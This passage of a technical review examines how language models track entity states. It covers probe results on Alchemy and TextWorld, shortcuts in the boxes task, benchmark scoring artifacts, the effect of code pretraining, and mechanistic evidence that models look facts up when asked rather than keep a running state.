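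| Changed to something else | 12.4% | 3.1% | 0.124 × 3.1 = 0.4 points |
| All beakers | 100% | | 76.4% |

The overall score of about 76% therefore comes almost entirely from the trivial cases. About one in 200 of the probe's correct answers came from non-trivial cases, so failing all of those cases would have lowered the overall score by less than half a percentage point.

A program could score higher than the probe on T5 without working out an amount or a colour. It would repeat the initial contents of every beaker, except that it would answer "empty" for the ones that ended up empty. This rule would get 87.6% of the beakers right, 12 points more than the probe.

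An earlier error analysis by Li and colleagues points the same way. The probe on BART was wrong about 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of the changed ones, and its error rate rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four. In 36.8% of its errors the probe gave the beaker's initial contents, and in the other 63.2% it predicted that the beaker was empty.

We can combine these figures with Kim and Schuster's if we assume that their 3.1% also holds for BART. For unchanged beakers, repeating the initial contents is correct, so the 13.3% of wrong answers there must all have been "empty". The probe also answered "empty" for roughly 80% of the emptied beakers, correctly, and for about 60% of those that changed in some other way, wrongly. It therefore detected fairly well that an instruction had affected a beaker, but then usually answered "empty" whatever the instruction had done.

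 Put simply, the probe detected fairly well that an instruction had affected a beaker, and then usually answered "empty" whatever the instruction had done.

Some of the cases that Kim and Schuster count as trivial still require a little inference. Alchemy's instructions are loosely worded, so a reader has to work out which beaker the worker meant before marking it as empty. The initial amount can matter too, since draining two units empties a beaker only if it held two. But following a changing world takes more than noticing which beakers somebody has used, and the linear probe failed on 97% of the cases that test this directly.

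#### The same problem in TextWorld

Kim and Schuster object to the TextWorld result because some of the probed facts hardly vary. The chest drawer is in the bedroom in every game, so a probe can learn to output "true" for this fact regardless of the transcript. Many facts that do vary still have the same value most of the time. A baseline that always gives the most common answer from the training data, without using the room descriptions or the player's commands, reaches 88.5%.

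T5's 96.9% is less impressive against that figure, but it isn't negligible. The baseline is wrong 11.5% of the time and the probe 3.1%, so the probe makes nearly three quarters fewer mistakes. The whole-state scores also favour the trained models, with 53.8% for T5 and at most 11.3% for random weights and the two simple rules. These results are harder to dismiss than those from Alchemy. But Kim and Schuster did not divide the TextWorld facts into trivial and non-trivial, so the scores do not show how often the probe was right about facts that had changed during the game.

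The errors in TextWorld varied by type of fact. BART's probe mislabelled 0.04% of facts about whether something was open, 1.2% about what was inside what, and 6.2% about what was on what. It did worst on compass directions between rooms, mislabelling 11.8%, although the map is the same in every game. Whether something is open usually depends on one recent command, which may contain the word "open", whereas a direction may depend on lines far apart in the transcript.

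### A stronger reader of the same activations

The failure on non-trivial beakers could be due to the probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a review of work on the idea that networks encode concepts linearly, describes a non-linear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The activations therefore contained information about that structure that a weighted sum could not fully extract.

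Li and colleagues found signs of this in Alchemy. They trained a BART decoder to write out the complete state from the encoder's activations, and it got 53.5% of the states entirely right, compared with 7.55% for the linear probe. With a randomly initialised model, the decoder got none entirely right.

Shortcuts could account for a good part of the 53.5%. If the non-trivial cases were spread evenly, about 40% of states (0.876⁷) would contain none of them, and the simple rule above would get those states right. The real share could be higher, because non-trivial beakers may cluster in the same texts. The decoder's score therefore suggests some real tracking, but does not establish it without a breakdown like Kim and Schuster's.

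A decoder is also a large network with access to every token of the input. It may have learned to follow the instructions itself, using the encoder only for information about what the text contains, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang found with larger probes. The zero for random weights does not rule this out, since a random encoder may scramble the text too badly for the decoder to learn from it.

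The advantage of pretrained models over randomly initialized ones is similarly ambiguous. It appears in both worlds and on both measures, and Kim and Schuster found it again when they trained T5 to give the contents of boxes. The pretrained version became almost perfect on new examples of the same format, while a T5 that started from random weights mostly answered that the box was empty. Pretraining evidently makes tracking much easier to learn from labelled examples, but this doesn't show that the model was tracking anything before it saw the labels.

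### Whether the model chooses possible instructions

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022), in *Baked-in State Probing*, tested the same kind of model by its predictions. They fine-tuned BART on Alchemy as Li and colleagues had, then gave it 100 texts, each with a set of candidate next instructions. Only some of the candidates were possible in the current state. An impossible one might be to drain an empty beaker. The researchers checked whether the instruction BART gave the highest probability was possible.

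The next instruction BART picked from the candidates was possible in 48% of the texts. Picking a candidate at random gives 45.56%, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points, so BART did no better than chance. Toshniwal and colleagues conclude that the model either fails to capture the state or fails to use it when predicting the next instruction, but the experiment can't show which. A probe may well recover some of a beaker's contents from activations that the decoder doesn't use.

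This seems to contradict the swap experiment, in which 96.2% of BART's continuations of the unmodified text A were possible, but the tasks differ considerably. The swap experiment used template sentences and a single instruction that emptied one beaker completely, and the model wrote the continuations itself. Toshniwal and colleagues used instructions from people and had the model rank whole sentences. A sentence's probability depends on its wording and length as well as on the state, so a short one like "mix it" may get a high probability even when there is nothing to mix. With 100 texts, the result is also uncertain by about five points in either direction.

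The measure can still detect a model that uses the state. Two other versions of BART, which Toshniwal and colleagues had trained on descriptions of the state, scored 70% and 74% on it.

### Putting the state into the training text

Their method requires the true state during training but not afterwards. A program converts the state into a sentence such as "the first beaker has 1 red, the second beaker has 2 purple", and the model sometimes has to produce this sentence. In the first version, the model learns two tasks side by side. With *p* as the weight of the state task, training minimises

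*L* = *p L*(state) + (1 − *p*) *L*(next instruction),

where each *L* measures how badly the model predicts the text in question. In the second version, the model learns in a random fraction of the examples to write the state first and then the next instruction. A special marker precedes every state description, so the researchers can later give the model this marker and have it write down the state, with no separate probe.

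| | Beakers correct | Whole states correct | Possible next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on instructions only | 75.0% (linear probe) | 7.6% (linear probe) | 48% |
| State as a separate task | 92.2% | 57.8% | 70% |
| State written before some instructions | 90.1% | 49.3% | 74% |

The 92.2% is the first score here that the simple rule, which scores 87.6%, cannot explain. Even if the model got every trivial beaker right, the other 4.6 points must come from the non-trivial 12.4%. It therefore got at least 37% of those right, compared with 3.1% for the linear probe on a model without such training. By the same reasoning, the version that scored 90.1% got at least 20% of them right.

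BART can therefore learn to work out amounts and colours after several instructions, given enough examples with the answers. The version that was best at reporting the state was not the best at choosing a possible instruction, which is further evidence that a model can have information without using it well. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that their method needs a known state that a program can turn into text, and that researchers have to decide what to ask about before training the model. Ordinary writing rarely comes with a known state of this kind.

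Li, Nye and Andreas (2022), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, tried to reduce the number of labels. They trained BART on 1,000 examples from TextWorld games and measured how often the game would accept the next command that the model wrote. With text alone, the figure was 79.4%. They then added state descriptions for 500 of the examples and had the model infer the missing ones. For an unlabelled text *T* with continuation *T′*, the procedure samples several possible state descriptions *S* and keeps the one with the highest value of

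*p*(*S* | *T*) × *p*(*T′* | *S*),

that is, a description that fits what came before and also makes the actual continuation likely. This raised the share of acceptable commands to 83.4%, about as much as adding 9,000 examples without labels, which gave 83.6%.

When the researchers gave the model every fact in the simulator's record, the share was 78.0%, no better than with text alone. It rose to 81.5% when they kept only facts about things the player had already encountered and could currently reach. The full record includes the contents of rooms that have not yet come up in the transcript, and a model cannot predict those from the text.

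## Tests that cannot be passed by copying or by spotting one word

The linear probe on Alchemy did well only on beakers that a reader could get right by repeating the opening sentence or by noticing a word like "drain". Kim and Schuster designed the boxes task to rule out both shortcuts. Success on cases where neither shortcut works is called non-trivial entity tracking.

"Entity Tracking in Language Models" (Kim and Schuster, 2023) sets four requirements for a test of whether a model tracks entities. The states should be unlike those common in training data. No single word or phrase should reveal the answer. Any examples used to train or prompt the model should share few words with the test. And the model shouldn't be able to answer by taking an example it has seen and filling in new names.

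| Requirement | An item that breaks it | An item that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual states | "Put the hammer into the toolbox." What does the toolbox contain? | "Box 4 contains the brain. Put the bell into Box 4." What does Box 4 contain? |
| No telltale word | "The fourth beaker has 3 red. Drain the fourth beaker." What is in it? | "The first beaker has 1 green, the second beaker has 2 green. Pour the second beaker into the first." What is in the first? |
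| Little word overlap | Example: "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3." Test: "Move the bell from Box 2 to Box 5." | Example: "Pick up the furby in Container A and place it into Container C." Test: "Move the bell from Box 2 to Box 5." |
| No slot-filling | Example: "Box 1 contains the car, Box 2 contains the map. Move the car from Box 1 to Box 2." Test: the same text with "bell" for "car" and "coat" for "map". | Same example. Test: "Box 1 contains the bell and the coat, Box 2 contains the rock. Move the coat from Box 1 to Box 2." |

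A model that has read about many toolboxes can guess that one contains a hammer without reading the sentence that says so. A model can also answer the slot-filling item by copying the example's answer for Box 2, "the car and the map", and replacing its nouns with those from the test. Copying fails when Box 1 contains two objects.

The standard version of the boxes task, which Kim and Schuster call the base version, uses the same templates in the examples and the test, so it doesn't meet the requirement about word overlap. They built a reworded version to meet it.

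#### A shortcut that remains

Every operation in the base version names the objects it affects, so an object's final location depends only on the last sentence that mentions it. Although no single word gives the whole answer, a reader could work out what is in Box 2 using only the last sentence that mentions each object, without tracking how the box's contents change.

Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, suspected that the task was too easy for this reason. They built a version that always uses the form "Move the contents of Box H to Box F", so the reader has to know what was in Box H. Their results don't settle whether this version is harder. A small five-layer network trained on the standard wording, with 32 operations per text, got all the boxes right in 84.6% of texts. The same kind of network got 97.0% on the new version,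 but those texts had anywhere from 1 to 31 operations, so many were short.

Tang and colleagues found clearer evidence of a shortcut. In the original data, each object name occurs in only one box at a time, and a removed object is gone from the whole world. A model can therefore succeed by dropping any object that appears after the word "remove", whichever box the sentence names. They wrote 300 items for each of three situations where this fails:

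| Situation | Correct result | Code Llama 13B wrongly drops the object | Llama 3.1 70B wrongly drops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | The hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still holds a pill | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 | The peach is in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

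The larger model nearly always accounted for the peach's return, but it often confused removing an object from one box with removing it from all of them. A model can make this mistake and still score high on the original task.

### Scoring by the number of operations

Kim and Schuster report accuracy by how many operations have affected the box in question, rather than as one overall figure. In the earlier example with a key, a watch and an apple, the key moves from Box 1 to Box 2 and the apple from Box 2 to Box 3. These moves affect Boxes 1 and 3 once each and Box 2 twice. If no operation has affected a box, a model can answer a question about it by copying the opening sentence, however many times the other boxes have changed.

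They also distinguish between boxes that end up with different contents and boxes that end up with what they started with. If somebody puts a car into a box and takes it out again, for example, the box returns to its initial state, and a model that ignores both actions would be right by accident.

An overall accuracy hides all this. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, give figures for Llama 7B and for FLoat, a version of it with extra training on arithmetic:

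| Operations on the box | Llama 7B | FLoat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.93% | 89.33% |
| One or more | 4.34% | 5.85% |
| All questions together | 28.67% | 27.55% |

The figures imply that about 26% of the questions concerned untouched boxes, since 0.26 × 97.93 + 0.74 × 4.34 is about 28.7. Nearly all of Llama's score comes from those questions. The overall scores also rank the two models in the wrong order, because FLoat is slightly better on the questions that require tracking and worse only on those that can be answered by copying.

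#### An untrained model that scores 42%

The problem persists in current tests. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes the boxes task as part of the official 2026 tests for the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that masked models, which learn to fill in hidden words, scored about 42% on the task before any training. The scoring method compares the probabilities a model gives to several possible answers, and the length and word frequency of those answers skewed the result.

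Splitting the score by number of operations showed the error: accuracy was lowest on questions with no operations and highest on questions with five, the reverse of what one would expect from tracking. Trained masked models in *Mask and You Shall Receive* (2025) scored between 40.0% and 44.2%, about the same as the untrained ones, so those scores may not reflect tracking.

*Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) reports a similar oddity. One model design scored 28.7% to 40.9% after training on the contest's smaller dataset but 14.7% to 22.0% after training on the larger one. It's hard to see why more text would make a model worse at tracking boxes, so the answer options may have skewed these scores too.

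Very small models can also receive only part of the question. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) tested models with a 128-token limit and cut the beginning off longer prompts. In the boxes task, the beginning describes the initial state. Doubling the limit to 256 tokens did not change which of two training corpora gave better results.

#### A baseline that knows where to look

Kim and Schuster compare models with a baseline that guesses only among plausible answers. It collects every object mentioned in the same clause as the box being asked about and outputs zero to three of them at random.

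In the earlier example, Box 6 starts with a glass and a knife, the glass moves to Box 4, and a guitar arrives from Box 2. The candidates are the glass, the knife and the guitar, and the correct answer is the knife and the guitar. If the baseline is equally likely to pick zero, one, two or three objects, its chance of being right is 1/4 × 1/3, or about 8%. If it instead picked from all the objects in a text that mentions fifteen, its chance would be 1/4 × 1/105, or about 0.2%.

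A model can beat the second kind of guessing just by finding the sentences that mention Box 6, but to beat Kim and Schuster's baseline it also has to use what those sentences say about the objects.

### The results from 2023

Kim and Schuster first tested models that are now several generations old, without training them on the task. Each prompt had an instruction, two worked examples, and a new text for the model to complete. The GPT models had to list the contents of all seven boxes at once. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, often stopped after the first box, so they asked it about each box separately.

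Only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI, consistently beat the baseline on boxes that had changed. Its accuracy fell as operations accumulated, but was still above 25% after seven. If errors were independent, that would mean it handled each operation correctly about 82% of the time.

Both sizes of Flan-T5 (250 million and 3 billion parameters) mostly repeated the initial state, so they were nearly always right about boxes whose contents ended as they began and nearly always wrong about the others. GPT-3 davinci also tended to repeat the initial state, but did so less reliably as more operations intervened. It has 175 billion parameters, so size alone was evidently not enough for a model to track the changes.

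#### Training T5 on the task

Kim and Schuster also fine-tuned T5 on the task. The model was almost perfect on new texts in the base format, and only slightly less accurate when it was trained on rare object names such as "pomelo" and "furby" and then tested on ordinary ones.

A harder split tested whether T5 had learned a procedure it could apply repeatedly. The training texts contained at most two operations, and the test texts contained up to twelve. Accuracy fell on longer sequences, but T5 still gave the correct contents in more than 45% of cases. A model that had only memorised what happens after one or two operations should do much worse.

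When the test wording also differed from the training wording, T5 trained on short sequences no longer beat the baseline. Kim and Schuster left open whether training on boxes transfers to tracking entities in more natural text.

### Does training on code help?

Training on code may help explain why some language models track entities and others don't. Kim and Schuster (2023) compared three GPT-3 models, trained mainly on text, with three GPT-3.5 models, trained on text and code. All three GPT-3.5 models did better.

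Training on human feedback or demonstrations could not explain the difference in performance. Two of the GPT-3 models had such training and still did worse than code-davinci-002, which was trained on code but not on human feedback. But OpenAI had disclosed little about these models, and they might have differed in other ways.

Kim and colleagues therefore turned to pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a base model and a version that its developers had trained further on code.

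| Base model and code version | Size (parameters) | Result on boxes with at least one operation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 7 billion | Small gain, mostly after one operation; neither beats the baseline |
| Llama 2 and Code Llama | 13 and 70 billion | Code version consistently better |
| DeepSeek and DeepSeek-Coder | 7 billion | Code version consistently better |
| Gemma and CodeGemma | 8 billion | Small gain after one or two operations; neither beats the baseline after more |

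The amount of code used in training may matter as well as the size of the model. DeepSeek-Coder's extra training used 2 trillion tokens, compared with 500 billion for Code Llama, and brought a clearer gain at the same model size.

Kim and colleagues also tried extra training on mathematics, another highly structured kind of text. Code Llama 34B got 45.46% of the non-trivial questions right, and Llemma 34B, the same model with further training on mathematics, got 47.86%. A version of Mistral trained on mathematics problems usually did worse than the original. A 70-billion-parameter Code Llama tuned to follow instructions did best overall, at 64.9%.

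#### What the pairs can show about cause

The pairs are much better evidence than the GPT comparison because the two models in each pair share a design and a starting point. They show that continued training on a lot of code usually improves scores on this task. The improvement appears in three model families, so a quirk of one company's training is unlikely to explain it.

The pairs don't show that code is special, because none was compared with a third model trained further on the same amount of ordinary text. Some of the gain could come from extra training of any kind. The mathematics models are a poor substitute for that control. The dataset used for the Mistral version is only 1.5 gigabytes, which Kim and colleagues put at about a hundredth of Code Llama's extra data, and Llemma had already been trained on code.

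The comparison also doesn't show that models need code to learn tracking, or which feature of code helps. Kim and colleagues suggest that tracking the values of variables in a program is good practice for tracking objects in a text. This is plausible, but the boxes task itself resembles a program, with numbered containers and one command per sentence, so code may help models more with this format than with tracking in general. Drożdż and Heilbron argue that the procedural format explains why tracking seemed to require large models and special data in earlier work, and they found human-level tracking in stories at only 410 million parameters.

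A stronger experiment would train models from scratch on mixtures that differ only in the share of code, then test them on both boxes and stories. Muennighoff and colleagues did something close to the training step in 2023. According to Fagnou and colleagues, Muennighoff's team found that using code for up to half of the pretraining data improved long-term state tracking without harming performance on natural language.

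### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The boxes task still separates small and older models, but it probably no longer separates the best ones when they can reason in writing. In 2026, Tang and colleagues published scores for two open models on a lightly reworded version, using prompts that did not ask for written reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the number of operations on the queried box.

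| Operations | Code Llama 13B, two examples | Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | Llama 3.1 70B, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 28.8 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 37.6 | 56.3 | 78.6 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 26.5 | 74.3 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 73.3 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 29.8 | 64.0 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 49.7 | 76.8 |
| 7 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 55.3 |

Given two examples, Llama 3.1 70B does far better than text-davinci-003 did on boxes after seven operations, but it still gets almost half of them wrong. The prompt matters as much as the model. After one operation, Llama 3.1 70B scores 28.8% without examples and 91.5% with them.

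The zigzag in the column without examples probably comes from errors on empty boxes. Most boxes in this version start with one object, and most operations add or remove one, so a box is usually empty only after an odd number of operations. Tang and colleagues note that many of Code Llama's errors came from failing to answer "nothing" for an empty box. Llama's low scores at one, three, five and seven operations are consistent with the same weakness.

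#### With and without written steps

Asking a model to write down intermediate states turns the task into a series of easy updates. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, measured the difference this makes on a task similar to the boxes task. Three people start with some points, then gain, lose or give each other points three to seven times. The model has to state one person's total, which always changes, so it cannot copy the answer from the start.

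Across 18 models, accuracy was 31.7% when the model could give only a short answer and 88.0% when it could write out its steps. Without written steps, accuracy fell from 52.4% when one update affected the person asked about to 18.2% when four or more did.

| Model | Correct out of 60, answer only | Correct out of 60, with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning off) | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 60 |
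| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 60 |
| Falcon3 7B | 17 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0 | 19 |

Twelve of the 18 models got all 60 items right when they wrote out their steps, so at this length that version of the test separates only the smallest models. Scores on the answer-only version still vary, but some of the variation is unrelated to tracking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60 with written steps and 0 with short answers, probably because it tended to explain itself and hit the 16-token limit, which cut off all of its answers on longer items.

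With 50 or more updates, no model that had to answer immediately got more than 2 of 20 items right. But the points task partly tests mental arithmetic. The changes can be added to the starting number in any order, so a model can find the final total without working out any intermediate state.

Written reasoning doesn't help every model. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, described three people in a line who repeatedly swap places, then asked whether one was to the left or right of another. After ten swaps, Llama 3 70B was right 52% of the time without written reasoning, which is close to chance, and 84% with it. GPT-3.5 stayed near chance either way. GPT-4o was right every time even without written reasoning.

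#### Harder worlds for current models

The newest models need longer or harder tests. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which ranks updates by how the new value depends on the old state. Setting a variable to a stated value ("x becomes 4") is easier than changing it relative to its current value ("add 5 to x"), and swapping two variables is harder still.

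Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna all did well when every update gave the new value directly. When updates changed a value relative to its current one or swapped values, the models' accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

The base boxes task is on the easy side of this divide, because "Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2" states the key's new location outright. The task is also very short, with at most twelve operations. In "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 2", however, the objects moved depend on everything that has happened to Box 1. Three such moves can swap the contents of two boxes if a third is empty. A long boxes text built from these operations would therefore include the kind of update that the leading models still get wrong.

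## Whether models keep a running state or look facts up when asked

Suppose a person reads a text about seven boxes and then has to name the contents of Box 1. They could keep a list of what each box contains and update it after every sentence, or they could wait for the question and then go back for the sentences relevant to Box 1. Both methods give the right answer on the boxes task, so accuracy alone cannot show which one a language model uses.

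Tang and colleagues turned the two methods into hypotheses about a model's activations. Take a short text of the kind they used:

> The spoon is in Box 0, the lemon is in Box 1, the coat and the drum are in Box 2. Put the coin into Box 1. Remove the drum from Box 2. Move the spoon in Box 0 to Box 1. Box 1 contains the

Under the running-state hypothesis, the model computes a new state after each operation, sᵢ = f(sᵢ₋₁, oᵢ), as the simulator does. By the end of the last operation, its activations at a single token should encode the contents of every box: Box 0 is empty, Box 1 holds the lemon, coin and spoon, and Box 2 holds the coat. This should hold whichever box the question names.

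Under the lookup hypothesis, the model never computes that full list. The activations at "Remove the drum from Box 2" carry information about that sentence only. When the model reaches the words "Box 1 contains the", it gathers the information about Box 1 from the text and combines it. It can't start earlier because, in a left-to-right model, the activations before the question can't depend on which box the question is about.

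### Why a running state is hard for a transformer

Nearly all these models are transformers, which pass the activations at each token up through a fixed stack of layers. At every layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) distinguish retrieving information this way from keeping a state up to date, and argue that transformers are much better suited to retrieval.

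Updating a running state is limited by the model's depth, because information only moves from lower layers to higher ones. If the model has worked out s₁ by layer 3, it can't combine s₁ with the second operation to get s₂ until layer 4, or compute s₃ until layer 5. A 40-layer model that updated its state one operation at a time would run out of layers after about 40 operations, and its lower layers could not use the latest state.

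For some sequences of updates, a model doesn't need the intermediate states because a function *g* gives the final state directly, sₙ = g(s₀, o₁, …, oₙ), and a few layers can compute it. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof by Fagnou's team that an entity tracking task with *n* changes requires log *n* + 1 layers. With base-2 logarithms, that is about five layers for twelve operations. A large model therefore has more than enough layers for the boxes task, but the limit on step-by-step updating favors another method.

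A model can get around the limit by reasoning in writing. When it writes down an intermediate state, those words become input to the bottom layer, so it can use all its layers again for the next update. This fits the large gains from written steps on the points task.

### Probes for every box and probes for one box

Tang and colleagues trained separate linear probes for each layer of CodeLlama 13B and Llama 3.1 70B. The probes used the activations at the final "the", just before the model names the first object.

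They trained one global probe for each of the dataset's 100 possible objects. Each global probe predicts either which of the seven boxes the object is in or "not present". They also trained a local probe for each object, which predicts only whether the object is in the box named in the question. In the example above, the global probe for the coat should output "Box 2", while the local probe should output "no". A third set of probes tested whether the text mentions the object.

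Most of the 100 objects do not appear in a given text, so a probe can get those right by always answering "not present". The researchers therefore also scored the probes on mentioned objects alone, which they call non-trivial accuracy. The term is looser here than in Kim and Schuster's work, because a mentioned object may never have moved.

In CodeLlama 13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 in every layer, with chance at about 0.12, while the local probes reached nearly 0.9, with chance at about 0.5. The mention probes also did well, so the model represents which objects the text mentioned, but does not organise them by box in a form that the global probes can decode. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern, and these results favour the view that models look facts up when asked.

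#### How far apart 0.3 and 0.9 really are

The two scores come from different tasks, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers on a statistical problem where both limits are known. On a new kind of data, one probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. The share recovered was 78% before and 82% after, so the lower score does not by itself show that the model had lost information.

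In the boxes task, the text determines the whole state, so the maximum score is 1 for both kinds of probe. The global probes cover at most (0.3 − 0.12) / 0.88, or 20%, of the range between chance and that maximum, and the local probes cover about (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 80%. But chance is too low a baseline for the local probes. The queried box is one of seven, so most mentioned objects are somewhere else, and a probe can score well by nearly always answering "no".

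Tang and colleagues took further measurements that show how misleading the accuracy is. They trained similar probes at other tokens and reported recall (the share of objects in the box that the probe identifies) and precision (the share of its "yes" predictions that are correct).

| Token probed in CodeLlama 13B | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in an operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
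| Box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| "the" at the end of the question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The first and last rows differ by one point in accuracy, but the probe in the first row misses most of the objects, and most of its "yes" predictions are wrong. Recall and precision are better evidence for lookup than the accuracy of 0.9. A probe can barely read the contents of a box at the operations that change it. It reads them much better once the question is complete, though it still misses more than a third of the objects.

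The evidence has two weak points. First, the probes at the box numbers read only the last layer, so they could miss a state that the model holds in a middle layer. Second, CodeLlama does poorly at the task in this setting, which has no instructions or worked examples. Even when empty boxes are excluded, it gives exactly the right contents in 12.6% of cases after one operation and 2.4% after seven. A model that cannot track the boxes would have no correct running state for the probes to find. The result for Llama 3.1 70B eases this second concern, since that model is right far more often and its global probes also fail.

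#### No sign of earlier states in earlier layers

A model might also work out a box's contents only after the question, applying the changes to that box in order, layer by layer. For Box 1 in the example, it would start with the lemon, then add the coin, then the spoon. If so, probes for the earliest of these states should do best in a lower layer than probes for the final one.

Tang and colleagues trained probes to read each earlier state and scored them on texts that the model had answered correctly. The earlier states became readable in roughly the same layers as the final state, with no peak in earlier layers, but the probes read them less accurately. We would expect this if the model computed only the final state, because a box's earlier contents overlap with its final contents. The model appears to process all the operations on the box at once.

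### A test that changes activations instead of probing them

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested the same two hypotheses without relying on probes. In their texts, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. One sentence then swaps the items of two boxes without naming the items. They used four Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

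Their main method was to run a model on two texts that differ in a word or two, copy the activations at one token from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changed to fit the first text.

Suppose the text swaps Boxes R and S and then asks what is in Box R, so the correct answer is "sock". Oh and Demberg found that information about the sock went straight from the word "sock" in the opening description to the end of the question, while information about the boxes went through the swap sentence. If the model had updated its state after the swap, information about the sock should have passed through an updated record of Box R, but they found no sign of that.

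They also compared copying activations from two places. A complete new state, if the model has one, should be present at the period that ends the swap sentence. Copying the activations there affected the answer mainly for one box. Copying them at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect, and for all three boxes. The model seems to store the swap and apply it when the question arrives. If the question names Box R, the model seems to look up Box S's original item where it appears in the text.

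A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters still ranked the right object first 89% of the time with all but 38 of its 672 attention heads disabled. (Attention heads are the separate units in a layer that carry information from token to token.) The full model did so 100% of the time, and the model with random sets of 38 heads did so 34% of the time. The test covers only a single swap in very regular text, so it can't show what a model does after ten swaps.

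### How a lookup handles removal

A lookup must still account for the changes in the text. For "put", Tang and colleagues traced a chain of attention heads. The chain links the box number in the question to the earlier mention of that box, gets the position of the object named there, and uses that position to copy the object's name. A similar chain, made up partly of different heads, handles the opening description.

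Removal is harder, because the model must avoid a word that has appeared in the text at least twice. The researchers worked out how it does this in three steps.

They first compared texts with and without a removal sentence. In CodeLlama 13B, adding the sentence raised the scores of most mentioned objects as possible next words, but raised the removed object's score much less, so that object fell in the ranking. It also fell, though not as far, when the question was about a different box from the one in the removal sentence. They found the same effect in most of the other models they tried, including two not trained on code, so it is probably not a by-product of code training.

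Next, they trained probes to detect whether an object had never been in a box, was in it, or had been taken out. The probes worked at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence. As the text grew longer, the signal weakened at the box number but stayed steady at the object's name.

Finally, they tested which signal the model uses. On 100 removal texts that the model had answered correctly, they erased the component of the activations that the probe relied on. When they erased it in an early layer at the object's name, the model listed the removed object again and usually kept the others. When they erased it at the box number, the model still left the removed object out.

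The model therefore relies on a tag attached to the object's name, although a probe can also read the removal at the box number. The tag is not tied to a box, so "Remove the drum from Box 2" makes the model less likely to name a drum in any box. "Move" involves the same tag and a second signal at the receiving box's number.

#### Three mistakes that the tag predicts

If removal works this way, a model should make mistakes when a removed object's name still belongs somewhere in the world. The researchers tested this prediction with the absent hat, the two pills and the returning peach.

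They then tried to repair the failures by erasing the tag at the object's name in whichever single layer worked best. The last column below is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the repair did not fix.

| Test | Model | Wrongly drops the object | Failures repaired | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an absent object | CodeLlama 13B | 84% | 66% | 29% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 59% | 20% |
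| Same-named objects in two boxes | CodeLlama 13B | 56% | 73% | 15% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 27% | 74% | 7% |
| Putting a removed object back | CodeLlama 13B | 62% | 24% | 47% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 50% | under 1% |

The repair fixes most failures in the first two tests. This is strong evidence that the tag causes them, even though readers could disagree about what removing an absent hat should do. The repair works much less well when the peach is put back, because the correct answer then depends on "put" coming after "remove", and erasing the tag does not supply that order. The 50% for Llama is based on only about three failures in 300 texts.

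Some of these tests are better evidence than others about whether a model keeps a running state. A model could keep a running list but delete objects from it by name alone, and it would then fail with the hat and the pill in the same way. The returning peach is more informative, because a model that updated its list in order would add the peach again. CodeLlama's 62% failure rate suggests that it gathers the operations without tracking their order. Llama's 1% failure rate is compatible with either a running state or a lookup that takes order into account, so the case for lookup in the larger model rests mainly on the probes.

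#### How the dataset hid the flaw

In the original boxes worlds, each object's name occurs only once, so a model that removed every drum when told to remove the one in Box 2 could still score 100%. Sorting the questions by number of operations would not reveal the faulty rule either.

Ordinary writing often uses the same name for different objects. Two people may each have a phone, and if one of them loses hers, the other still has his. A dataset can easily test whether a model keeps such objects separate by putting an object with the same name in several boxes. Tang and colleagues thought of doing so only after looking at how the models handled removal.

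### Models trained to track shuffles

Other transformers do work out a full state as they read. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, both small by current standards, to follow sequences of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Each shuffle was written as a numeric code rather than in English. For example, 42315 moves the first object to fourth place and leaves the second where it is. After every shuffle, the model had to output the arrangement of all the objects.

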